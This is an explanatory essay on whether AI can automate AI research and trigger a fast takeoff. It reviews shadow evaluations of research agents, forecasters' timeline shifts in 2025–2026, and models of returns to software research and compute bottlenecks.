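In most benchmarks of AI research, agents try to improve a score. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists the main ones. In MLE-Bench, agents enter 75 data-science competitions. RE-Bench has seven research-engineering problems that human experts have also tried under time limits. In PostTrainBench, agents try to improve small language models with further training. In MLS-Bench, which is more recent, they try to find better machine-learning methods but can change only a small part of the code. In some other tests, agents have beaten expert results, for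 example at training a small language model faster. But the people who design these tests have already decided what to improve and how to measure it.

Other developers have submitted AI-written papers to academic conferences. A workshop's reviewers scored one of three papers by AI Scientist-v2 above the acceptance threshold, and a major conference accepted one by another system, Zochi, whose developers had helped prepare the manuscript. Kirgis and colleagues don't put much weight on this evidence. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the results suggested that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. A company can also submit many papers and mention only the successes.

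They also tried what they call a shadow evaluation. They took questions from two unpublished papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS and asked an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 to answer them. One question was about how to describe and control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model has changed in character. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on Claude, and chips for experiments. An author of each original paper then graded the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would.

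The two papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had done all the engineering without human help, except with a fault in the software that ran them. They reviewed the literature, fixed crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of eleven colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected them to hit errors they couldn't resolve.

The agents' first ideas were also good, and resembled the ones the authors had started with. But the agents gave up on those ideas after small, weak experiments. The agent working on changes in data rejected six approaches within 14 hours. With more than 100 hours left, it settled on arguing that no such method could work, and its reviewer called the argument "proof by example". Over many drafts, an AI reviewer never recommended accepting either paper. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims rather than starting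 again. Both finished with more than half of their Claude budget unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software. This agent found better data, but it spent its $3,000 budget in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, which left little to test the best one properly. Its paper had many of the same faults.

Two questions are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Some of the lead researchers were also known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, though they published the reviews and many of the logs so that others could check their interpretation. The agents had six days for questions that the authors had worked on for months, but they left so much time or money unused that a longer deadline probably wouldn't have helped.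 A stronger model might do better, but the researchers couldn't test Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic had restricted its abilities in AI research.

### Which parts are close to automation?

Engineering is close to automated where people can specify the result and a program can check it cheaply. According to Greenblatt, that covers some of the work at AI companies, such as building internal tools and writing fast code for an experiment that someone has already specified exactly. Most of the work there isn't like this. For example, checking a change to a full-scale training run may take an expensive experiment.

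Agents can also launch and repair experiments, but they are much worse at deciding how much to spend on them. They are furthest from automating the choice of what to try. Greenblatt thinks their judgement is improving much more slowly than their other abilities, and that they are at least several years from matching the best human researchers at getting results from limited computing power.

AI could speed up research substantially before then. Greenblatt believes that much of the progress at AI companies comes from fairly routine research, so AIs that are very fast engineers with mediocre research taste would still help a lot. Partly for this reason, he raised his probability that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15 percent to a little under 30. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge they don't know how much progress at the leading companies depends on open-ended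 research of the kind their agents failed at. If very little of it does, their result is weaker evidence about when takeoff could begin.

Research taste may also become easier to train. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* suggests that some tasks may look impossible to check partly because current models are weak. In the shadow evaluations, AI reviewers found many of the same faults as the human experts, though they buried the serious ones among minor complaints. But both papers reviewed were bad, so the evaluations didn't test whether AI can tell good research from bad. If it can do so reliably, companies could use its verdicts as rewards in reinforcement learning.

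## Why did many observers move toward slower views in 2025?

In 2025 many people who follow AI closely moved their forecasts earlier and then, from about the summer, later again. One reason for the reversal was that models trained for mathematics and coding were still poor at much other work. Wiblin (2026), who hosts a podcast for the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, tries to explain the swing in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*

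The heads of AI companies began 2025 with confident statements. Sam Altman of OpenAI said his company knew how to build AGI. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought AGI was probably three to five years away, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected a "country of geniuses in a data centre" within two or three years. In April, the scenario *AI 2027* described AI taking over all AI research in 2027, followed by an intelligence explosion.

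According to Wiblin, forecasters on the website Metaculus expected AGI in July 2031 at the start of 2025, and in November 2033 a year later. He also says that forecasts ended up later than they had been before reasoning models existed, but these two dates can't show that because OpenAI had already announced o1 and o3 when 2025 began. By July 2026 the forecast had moved earlier, to October 2032, according to Metaculus's list of questions on AGI.

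### What cooled expectations

Developers had earlier found that training a model to follow instructions on some tasks made it helpful on almost all of them. Many people hoped that the gains from reasoning training would spread in the same way, from problems with checkable answers to messier ones. Wiblin says it became clear during 2025 that this wasn't happening. Models got much better at mathematics and code but still couldn't reliably book a flight. A senior employee at an AI company told him this had ruled out one path to very rapid progress. The limited spread was therefore a reason to expect a slower takeoff as well as a later one.

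Cost was another reason. Wiblin says that more than two thirds of the improvement in reasoning models came from letting them think for longer, and that there weren't enough chips to repeat that increase in thinking time. He relies mainly on Ord's work on the cost of reasoning training. Ord's figure of one millionth refers to the information a model receives on long tasks, but Wiblin treats it as a measure of overall training efficiency. Wiblin also gives an example that weakens the cost argument. OpenAI spent about $4,500 per question to do well on the ARC puzzles in late 2024, and a year later it matched that result for $11.

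People also noticed that AI was improving faster in demonstrations than in ordinary work. In July, METR's trial found that AI slowed experienced programmers down. If each improvement to AI is harder to find than the last, a company whose AI writes 95 percent of its code might only maintain its old pace of research.

Wiblin wasn't very confident in this explanation, because AI companies had repeatedly found something new to scale up when an older method stopped producing gains. He also reports that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen twice as fast since April 2024 as before, and that GPT-5 fit the faster trend. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts the increase in speed at about 90 percent. Expectations had fallen because people doubted that this pace could last.

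### Greenblatt's update after GPT-5

Ryan Greenblatt had thought there was a reasonable case for very fast progress in 2025, which might have produced a model with an eight-hour time horizon by August. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon less than half as long. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he cut his probability that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25 percent to 15, but his probability for the start of 2033 fell only from 50 percent to 45. He thought a year of steady progress made it safer to extend METR's trend, which nearly offset the lack of a sudden jump.

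He expected horizons to double about every 170 days. For AI to automate all AI research by 2029, he thought it would probably have to complete month-long tasks with 80 percent reliability by the start of 2028. Horizons would have to double every 96 days to reach that point, and he put the chance of that at about 25 percent. Even then, he expected automating research engineering to take well over a year, and automating everything else to take perhaps another 3 to 18 months. He changed his dates but didn't argue that progress would be slower once AI was doing all the research.

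His forecast of 170 days soon looked too slow. It implied a horizon of about seven and a half hours by February 2026, starting from GPT-5, but METR measured 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 that month. The measurement was too uncertain to rule out his forecast, but in 2026 he raised his probability of full automation by the end of 2028 to a little under 30 percent, more than reversing his earlier cut.

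### Patel on learning at work

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) thought AI lacked the ability to keep learning on the job, and that longer time horizons wouldn't supply it. He had spent more than a hundred hours trying to get language models to tidy transcripts, pick out clips and help write essays. He rated them five out of ten at these jobs, and they never got better. A human editor notices small mistakes and learns what the audience likes. A model can pick up some of this during a session but loses it when the session ends.

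Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by letting each student make one attempt, then sending them away and writing instructions for the next student. Nobody would learn to play that way, however good the instructions became. He called the missing ability *continual learning*.

Patel's argument was partly about economic effects. An Anthropic researcher had told him that even if AI progress stalled, companies could automate white-collar jobs within five years by collecting data on each task. Patel thought less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear if progress stalled. He gave even odds that by 2028 an AI could do a small business's taxes from start to finish, and that by 2032 one could learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does.

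Patel didn't expect a slow takeoff once AI could learn as people do. Copies of one AI could work in every job in the economy and combine what they learned, so it might become superintelligent quickly even if nobody improved its algorithms. By December he was more cautious about predicting a fast takeoff. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, a post on his Dwarkesh Podcast blog, Patel (2025) argued that laboratories wouldn't need to train models separately to use a web browser or Excel if they were close to building such an AI. He wrote that human-level continual learning might take another 5 to 10 years. He expected it to arrive in stages, so the first company to make progress on it wouldn't get far ahead of the others.

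Two replies to Patel's June essay questioned whether AI had to learn on the job before takeoff could begin. Kokotajlo expected AI to become a superhuman programmer first and then speed up AI research so much that a discovery Patel expected in 2032 would come within a year. Greenblatt likewise thought AI would probably automate AI research before it could learn on the job as efficiently as the best people. If they were right, Patel's argument was a good reason to doubt that AI would soon replace his editors, but a much weaker reason to expect a late takeoff.

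### Karpathy's decade

In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told Patel that AGI was about ten years away. Fortune (2025) reported that the interview shocked the technology industry. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he said AI agents couldn't yet do an intern's job because they weren't intelligent enough, couldn't use computers well and didn't remember what people told them. He thought these problems were solvable but difficult. His ten-year estimate was an intuition based on about 15 years of watching predictions in the field.

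Karpathy had just written nanochat, a program of about 8,000 lines that covers every step of building a small chatbot. Coding agents had been little help. He had written his own routine to synchronize eight chips, and the agents kept trying to replace it with the standard one. They were more useful for routine code, and for rewriting one component in Rust, where he had a working version to copy and tests to check the result. Patel pointed out that people who expect an intelligence explosion are counting on AI to write new kinds of code for AI research. Karpathy agreed that the agents' difficulty with such code was one reason his timelines were longer.

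Karpathy also doubted that takeoff would look like a break with the past. He saw AI as a continuation of compilers and search engines, with people gradually handing over more of their work, and he expected AGI to blend into economic growth of about 2 percent a year. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, called this position indefensible, partly because he thought it contradicted the premise that the AI was AGI.

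Karpathy's complaint about code was out of date within a year. The Bun translation was the kind of work he had said agents did well, but agents in the shadow evaluations also handled the engineering for new research and struggled mainly with choosing and testing ideas. His point about memory has held up better, since Patel was still complaining in November 2026 that AI couldn't be his video editor.

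### AI as a normal technology

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the case for a slower view before expectations cooled, in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed the world but which they call normal because people adopted them gradually and kept control of them. They reject the view of AI as something like a separate species that might become superintelligent.

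"AI as Normal Technology" divides the rise of a technology into three stages. Jotwell, a journal of legal reviews, illustrates them with law firms: building a new language model is invention, using it to make a better legal research tool is innovation, and getting law firms everywhere to adopt the tool is diffusion. Nearly all progress in generative AI had been invention. Diffusion takes much longer because organisations have to change how they work. This is mainly an argument about economic effects, and it could be right even if the models improved very quickly.

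The results so far are mixed. Programmers using AI wrote far more code but released only somewhat more software, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. Yet AI revenue grew faster than even optimists had predicted. Wiblin describes a group of forecasters who expected the combined annual revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it reached $30 billion.

Narayanan and Naam also doubted that AI's contributions to AI research would lead to a takeoff. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude was leading about a quarter of the company's AI research work. Narayanan replied that even if AI did every task people could specify, people would still have to do the essential but hard-to-define work between those tasks. He also thought that researchers using similar models might end up with similar ideas, in which case each could get more done without the field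 moving any faster. Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* had argued that month that the feedback from AI to AI research was too weak to sustain itself.

METR's report on Anthropic two months later is evidence against part of Narayanan's argument. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI caused most of the increase. But Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* notes that Anthropic had removed much of the data from the public version of the report, and that its spending on computing power was growing even faster than its models' abilities.

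Narayanan still holds his view, but in *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) he says it applies "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement causes a sudden break. This condition makes his view a weaker guide to takeoff, because the dispute over takeoff is about whether such a break is coming.

### Patel changes his mind

Early in 2026, Patel would still have said that superintelligence was most of a decade away. In November, he wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he expected it by 2030 and possibly in 2027 (Patel, 2026). He thought AI might match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years or even a couple of months, and he now expected this to start a fast takeoff, with a great deal of progress in a single year.

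AI's progress in mathematics changed his mind most. In autumn 2026, just over a year after the Olympiad gold, OpenAI announced a solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous open questions in mathematics. Its model took 88 hours, according to Patel.

Ord had pointed out that AI was proving things other people had asked about, with little sign that it could ask deep questions or open up new fields. Patel replied that AI had solved a famous problem without those abilities, and that AI research needs them less than mathematics does. Mathematicians mostly want to understand something, and value a proof partly for the ideas it leads to, while an AI company wants a method that makes its models better. If AI can try thousands of combinations of known ideas and keep the ones that work, the company doesn't need a new theory. Patel gave the example of the transformer, the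 design behind modern language models. A researcher at Anthropic had told him that people could have invented it two years earlier from existing ideas.

One critic objected that the hard part of AI research is deciding what to measure. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, answered that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. He still thinks AI is worse than people at almost every job, but he now thinks this doesn't matter much for takeoff, because AI that is good only at AI research could build successors that are good at everything else. Kokotajlo had made much the same argument to him in 2025.

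Greenblatt's tests from earlier in 2026 are a reason to doubt the comparison with mathematics, because agents made little progress on his AI research task even though the result was easy to check. The models have improved since then, but checking a proof still costs far less than testing a new training method on a large model.

Other people also changed their forecasts that autumn. Ege Erdil's 2025 episode of Patel's podcast was titled *AGI is still 30 years away*. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gives 2040 as his median date for full automation and a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029. Many others moved to earlier dates after METR's report on Anthropic. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agreed with the direction of the change but thought they should have made it months before, since the companies had already described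 how fast they were progressing. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, had been just as critical of readers who adopted their view after GPT-5. They asked how good anyone's evidence could have been if one product release was enough to change their mind.

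## How strong must the feedback from AI to AI research be, and what did the 2025 estimates find?

Naam claims that the feedback from AI to AI research is too weak to sustain itself. To do so, it would have to be strong enough to outpace the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. The main estimates from 2025 consider only AI software, which means everything that improves AI except more or better chips, including algorithms, training data and the code around a model. If software improvements alone kept AI progress accelerating on a fixed stock of chips, that would be a *software intelligence explosion*.

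Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, imagine an AI that does all AI research and writes one paper a month. After two papers, its software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two copies. Suppose the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18. Two copies need three months to write six papers, and four copies need four and a half months to write 18. Progress slows even though the workforce keeps growing, because each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last.

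Now suppose the second doubling takes only three papers, and each later one takes 50 percent more papers than the last. The first three doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months and a little over 1 month, and in theory the software becomes infinitely efficient after eight months. The tipping point is where each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the one before.

### The returns to software research

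Researchers usually count effort instead of papers. If *S* is the efficiency of AI software and *E* is all the research effort that has ever gone into it, the basic model is:

*S* is proportional to *E*^*r*

The exponent *r* is the *returns to software research*. It is the number of times software doubles in efficiency when cumulative research effort doubles.

To double *S*, researchers have to multiply *E* by 2^(1/*r*). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much new effort as the one before. But once AI does all the research, doubling the efficiency of the software also doubles the number of researchers the chips can run, which halves the time any given amount of work takes. So:

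time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(1/*r* − 1)

Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1, because each doubling takes less time than the last, and slows if *r* is below 1. The table shows five doublings, a 32-fold improvement, assuming the first takes six months.

| *r* | Length of each doubling, in months | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 6, 8.1, 10.9, 14.6, 19.7 | 59 months |
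| 1 | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 30 months |
| 1.2 | 6, 5.3, 4.8, 4.2, 3.8 | 24 months |

Crossing the threshold makes little difference at first. Software with an *r* of 1.2 completes five doublings only six months sooner than software with an *r* of 1. The gap then widens, and ten doublings take about 27 years with an *r* of 0.7, five years with an *r* of 1 and just over three years with an *r* of 1.2. With an *r* of 1.2, the formula gives infinite efficiency after 55 months, which is impossible, so *r* must eventually fall as software approaches its physical limits.

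The starting pace also matters, because a fast start could produce a fast takeoff even if the feedback was too weak to sustain it. Eth and Davidson consider a case in which the first doubling takes one month because the many new automated researchers have already sped up progress. Even with an *r* of 0.7, software then improves about thirtyfold in just under a year before progress slows. They compare this, very roughly, to the yearly improvement in the best AI systems when they wrote, which came from better chips and higher spending as well as software. With an *r* of 3, the fifth doubling would take less than five days.

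### Estimating r from human research

No one has observed AI doing all of AI research, so researchers estimate *r* from human research. The simplest method divides the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Between 2012 and 2022, the efficiency of training computer-vision systems doubled about every nine months. If the number of researchers doubled every 13 months over the same period, *r* would be 13 divided by 9, or about 1.4.

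Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, used a fuller equation from the economist Charles Jones:

growth rate of *S* = θ × *I*^λ / *S*^β

*I* is the research effort at a given time and θ is a constant. λ measures how much additional people contribute when they work in parallel, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as software improves. *r* equals λ/β, and the basic model above is the case where λ = 1. The researchers, all then at Epoch AI, measured effort by counting the people who had published papers in each field.

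| Field | Central estimate of *r* | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 |
| Solving logic problems | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 |
| Linear programming (a kind of optimisation) | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 |

Three of the four ranges include 1. Each estimate also rests on a single average rate of progress. Erdil and colleagues started from an assumption that allowed values anywhere from 0.03 to 37, and they warn that they had too little data to check whether the equation fitted these fields.

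Chess had by far the best data, with 255 measurements of the program Stockfish between 2013 and 2024. Effort was measured by the number of tests its developers ran each day. Dividing the growth rates gave an *r* of 2.4, but fitting the full equation gave only about 0.8, so the simpler method had overestimated *r* by a factor of about three. Chess was the only field with a central estimate below 1, though the estimate was too uncertain to rule out a value above 1.

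In chess, there was some evidence that more effort led to faster progress. But when Erdil and colleagues ran the same check on American productivity since 1948, they couldn't rule out that research effort had made no difference. Productivity and the number of researchers had both risen so steadily that the effect of adding researchers could hardly be separated from the passage of time. AI research has the same problem, since its staff, computing power and results have all been growing together.

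None of these estimates is for language models. In March 2025, Eth and Davidson could cite only a preliminary, internal Epoch AI analysis, which suggested that *r* for language models was at least as high as for vision. Other models of AI's future use the same few estimates. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation could affect the economy, takes its default *r* of 1.25 from Erdil and colleagues. Several forecasts may put *r* a little above 1 only because they share a source.

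### How Eth and Davidson adjusted the estimates

Eth and Davidson thought the historical figures were too low in one respect, because they measure only how efficiently developers can train a model to a fixed standard. Software research also makes models more capable, and developers can improve a model after its initial training. Allowing for both, they put their best guess for *r* between 1 and 4.

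Eth and Davidson then lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had ever more computing power for experiments, whereas a software intelligence explosion would happen without that growth. They concluded that an explosion was "at least decently likely" but that nobody could be confident either way. Their adjustments were large compared with the estimates' distance from 1, and they made most of them by judgement.

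Later that year, Davidson and Houlden went through the adjustments one at a time in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), a paper from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. They started from the vision estimate, which they considered the best available.

| Adjustment | *r* afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting point: computer vision | 1.4 |
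| Better training also makes models more capable | 2.8 |
| Developers improve models after training | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| No larger hardware offers easy new ideas | 1.7 |
| Ideas get harder to find before AI takes over the research | 1.2 |

The first adjustment doubles *r*. Small machine-learning experiments suggested multiplying it by about 1.7, and studies of human productivity suggested 2.5. Davidson and Houlden gave more weight to the experiments but settled on 2. If they had used 1.7 and changed nothing else, the final figure would have been about 1.0, which is the threshold. To reflect this uncertainty, they used a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for *r*, which gave it about a 60 percent chance of starting above 1.

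### How much progress would fit into a year?

Forethought's model has three inputs besides *r*, because knowing that progress would accelerate isn't enough to predict how far it would go. The model starts when AI can do all AI research, which Davidson and Houlden define as replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AIs that think 30 times as fast. This would make the supply of research labour 900 times as large, while the supply of chips stayed the same.

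One input is the initial speed-up. Progress wouldn't become 900 times faster, because the researchers would still need chips for experiments and would get in each other's way. Five AI researchers surveyed guessed that overall AI progress would be 2 to 20 times faster, with an average of about 5. Davidson and Houlden assumed that software accounts for half of AI progress, so they converted the average to a tenfold speed-up in software. Other methods gave figures such as 15, 21 and 28. Davidson and Houlden chose a range from 2 to 32 with a median of 8, partly because less capable AI would already have found some of the easy improvements.

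Davidson and Houlden also had to guess how far software could improve before reaching its limits. They assumed that training the first AI able to do all the research would take about 10²⁸ operations, while a human brain performs perhaps 10²⁴ in a lifetime of learning. Matching human efficiency would therefore be an improvement of about 10,000 times. AI should be able to go further, because people learn from limited, badly organised material and their brains have biological constraints. Davidson and Houlden estimated the total room for improvement at 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, or 6 to 16 years of AI progress at the recent rate.

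In the model, *r* falls steadily to zero over this distance. With the median values, it drops from 1.2 to 1 a sixth of the way along, after a little under two years' worth of progress. Progress would then start to slow, though it would still be much faster than before automation.

The last input, *p*, measures how much an increase in research labour raises the pace of progress. If labour doubles, the pace rises by a factor of 2^*p*. Davidson and Houlden used a median of 0.3, because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work and because labour is only one of the things research needs. The formula for doubling times becomes:

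time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(*p*(1/*r* − 1))

When *p* is 1, this is the basic model. Progress still accelerates only if *r* is above 1, but a smaller *p* makes both acceleration and slowdown gentler. With an *r* of 1.2, each doubling takes 11 percent less time than the last in the basic model, but only about 3 percent less when *p* is 0.3.

Davidson and Houlden ran the model many times with inputs drawn from these ranges. The table shows the share of runs in which software alone produced at least the stated amount of progress, measured in years of total AI progress at the recent rate.

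| Progress | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

They round the one-year figures to 60 and 20 percent and say nobody should trust the exact numbers. For comparison, going from GPT-2 to the first ChatGPT took about three years, and going from there to o3 took another three. They think fitting 30 years of progress into one would require a fundamentally new approach to AI.

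The feedback contributes surprisingly little to the one-year figures. Software is half of AI progress in this model, so getting three years of progress in one year requires software to improve six times as fast as before. The range for the initial speed-up already gives a 60 percent chance of more than six, and a 17 percent chance of the twentyfold speed-up needed for ten years of progress. The results would be almost the same if the pace never changed after the initial jump, because progress accelerates in some runs and slows in others, and over a year the two roughly cancel out.

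Without the feedback, the initial speed-up would give about a 21 percent chance of three years' progress in four months, about half the chance in the full model. *r* therefore has a large effect on how sudden the fastest part of takeoff would be, but whether there is a year of very rapid progress depends more on the size of the initial speed-up. The evidence for that size is mostly researchers' guesses.

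Davidson and Houlden also tried a version in which AI speeds up research gradually over five years before it takes over completely. The chance of three years' progress in one hardly changed, but the chance of ten years' progress in one rose to 32 percent. They think it rose because that version started earlier, with a higher *r* and more room for software to improve. The results were almost the same in another version, where laboratories had to spend some of their gains on shortening training runs so that new models could keep up with the research.

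### Are the inputs too uncertain to use?

Some readers thought the model was much more elaborate than the evidence justified. One asked why Davidson and Houlden had allowed for only a 3- to 30-fold gain from fundamental improvements on the brain's way of learning, rather than 300-fold or three-million-fold. The reader worried that people who saw only the headline percentages would assume they came from measurements of how far software could improve.

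Davidson agreed that this input was especially speculative. He had asked people with relevant knowledge to guess, then had others review the guesses. He defended the calculation, arguing that it shows what the guesses imply and lets critics substitute their own. When another reader pointed out that the listed gains added up to a higher limit than the one in the paper, he reran the model with the upper end of the range raised by six orders of magnitude. The chance of ten years' progress in a year rose by about ten percentage points, while the chance of three years' progress barely changed. The three-year estimate is therefore fairly safe from this objection, though it still depends on the initial speed-up.

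Readers also objected to counting data as software. Language models improved quickly partly because developers could train them on text that people had already put on the internet, and even a million automated researchers couldn't find another source of text that large. Davidson called the treatment of data one of the model's biggest weaknesses. He thought AI might make up for the shortage by producing material aimed at the skills that models lack, since most internet text is poorly suited to teaching them.

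The model also treats a smarter researcher as equivalent to some number of ordinary ones. This may work for small differences, but an AI much more intelligent than any person might have ideas that no number of ordinary researchers would reach. Davidson estimated the value of small gains in ability and assumed that larger gains would add value at the same rate. Nobody can check this assumption against people, because no person has ever been that capable.

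### Epoch AI's case for experiments

Epoch AI, which produced the original estimates, argued later in 2025 that the existing data weren't enough to determine whether *r* was above 1. Two of its researchers, one of them a co-author of the 2024 estimates, calculated *r* for language models in two ways. When they measured research effort by the number of papers, the central estimate was above 1 and higher than for vision or reinforcement learning. But paper counts miss ideas from other areas of research. The transformer, for instance, uses residual connections, a technique that owes a lot to work on computer vision.

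The other calculation used OpenAI's growth. Its spending on computing power had been rising about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while language models became roughly three times as efficient to train each year. If computing power counts for two thirds of research effort and staff for one third, *r* is just under 1. This method leaves out academic research, which probably grew more slowly than OpenAI. Including it would lower the growth in effort and raise *r*.

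Epoch AI added that if computing power is two thirds of research effort, holding it fixed could cut all of its estimates to a third, which would put them below 1. Forethought cut its own estimate by only a quarter for the same reason. If Forethought had cut it to a third and kept its other adjustments, its final figure would be about 0.5 instead of 1.2.

More data of the same kind might not help, because the equation may not apply. Jones devised it for whole economies, in which the number of researchers and their results grow by a few percent a year. An intelligence explosion would multiply the number of researchers many times within a few years. The equation also sets no limit on how much work researchers can do at once. It therefore implies that enough researchers could improve software by any amount in five minutes, but some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

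Epoch AI therefore wanted experiments. One could give researchers randomly chosen amounts of computing power and measure how much each of them improved an algorithm. This would show how much progress depends on computing power, which is hard to tell from the historical record because everything in it grew together. Other experiments could separate the gains from better data from the gains from better algorithms, or test whether methods that work in small training runs also work in large ones. Epoch AI didn't expect these experiments to resolve the dispute completely, because testing a method at the scale of the largest models takes as much computing power as training one, and very few organisations have that much.

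## Could compute or hard-to-find ideas stop the feedback, and what do the 2026 models say?

The experiments Epoch AI wanted would test the most common objection to a software intelligence explosion, that automation multiplies research labour but not chips. If labour can't replace experiments, millions of automated researchers would soon be waiting for the same chips, and progress would barely speed up. James Bradbury had raised this objection with Aschenbrenner.

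### Can more researchers make up for fewer experiments?

Economists use the *elasticity of substitution*, σ, to measure how easily one input can replace another. Suppose researchers become twice as expensive relative to computing power. If σ is 0, a laboratory keeps the same amount of computing power per researcher, because extra chips are useless without extra people. If σ is 1, it uses twice as much per researcher, and if σ is 2, four times as much. When σ is below 1, a shortage of one input limits how much adding more of the other can raise output.

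Forethought's model assumed that automation would multiply research labour by 900. The table shows how that would change total research effort if the number of chips stayed fixed and labour and computing power started out equally important.

| σ | Research effort with 900 times the labour | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no change | no change |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0.8 | 8 times | 16 times |
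| 1 | 30 times | no limit |
| 2 | 240 times | no limit |

Tom Davidson replied to the compute objection in 2025. He argued that economists had mostly measured σ in ordinary industries, where labour and capital change gradually, so their figures are a poor guide to what happens when a workforce suddenly grows many times over. Like Aschenbrenner, he expected AI researchers to get more out of each chip, partly by running smaller experiments.

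Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ at AI companies. They first worked out how σ affects whether an explosion can happen. If σ is above 1, an explosion requires the usual condition, that *r* (the returns to software research) is above 1. If σ is exactly 1, *r* multiplied by labour's share of research effort must be above 1, which is why Epoch AI thought fixed computing power might cut its estimates to a third. If σ is below 1, a fixed supply of chips eventually caps research effort, and progress can keep accelerating only if each discovery makes the next one easier. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then have started an explosion without AI.

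They collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering 2014 to 2024, and checked how much computing power per employee rose as wages increased relative to the price of computing power. This gave a σ of 2.58, so labour could easily replace computing power.

But as models get larger, useful experiments may need more computing power too. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated the calculation using the number of experiments each company could run at close to the size of the largest models. This time they estimated σ at −0.10, a value that is impossible in their model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without more large experiments.

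The two results differ because the price of computing power fell while the price of a large experiment rose. In both calculations, companies spent a growing share of their money on computing power. If its price was falling, they were replacing labour with something cheaper, which suggests a high σ. But models grew faster than chips got cheaper, so the price of a nearly full-sized experiment rose faster than wages. If companies spent a growing share on experiments despite that, they probably couldn't easily use labour instead, which suggests a low σ.

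The first result is doubtful because it changed a great deal after allowing for the size of the models, which shouldn't have happened if it were right. It also falls to 0.89, just below the threshold, when Whitfill and Wu calculate computing prices another way.

The second result depends on much worse data. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing power, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing power, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption keeps the number of large experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI used 90 percent of its research and development computing power in 2024 on experiments and 10 percent on final training runs, a ratio of experiments to training of nine to one instead of one to three. Using the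 wrong ratio wouldn't bias σ if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

Even if the second result is right, the number of useful experiments could grow without more chips. If researchers can predict how a method will work at full size from a test a thousandth as large, the same chips can run a thousand times as many tests. Whitfill and Wu's condition for an explosion assumes that this ability stays fixed, but Davidson expects AI to improve it.

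### Methods that pay off only at large scale

Small experiments are less useful if the most important methods do little at small scale. An earlier study estimated that better algorithms made training language models about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) investigates where that gain came from.

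Gundlach and colleagues trained small language models with and without particular improvements and measured how much more computation the models without them needed to perform equally well. Most improvements reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two, and all of them together reduced it by less than a factor of ten. Even after adding other methods from published research, they could explain less than a hundredfold gain in efficiency at small scale.

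Most of the rest came from two changes that matter more as computing power grows. One was the move from the LSTM, an older kind of neural network that reads text one piece at a time, to the transformer. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's computation to reach a low level of performance, but about a 29th to reach a higher one. Extending the trend to the computing power of 2023 gave a 352-fold advantage. The other change was DeepMind's 2022 finding that developers should train a model of a given size on more text, which added a factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, the two changes account for 88 percent of the gain that Gundlach's team could reconstruct.

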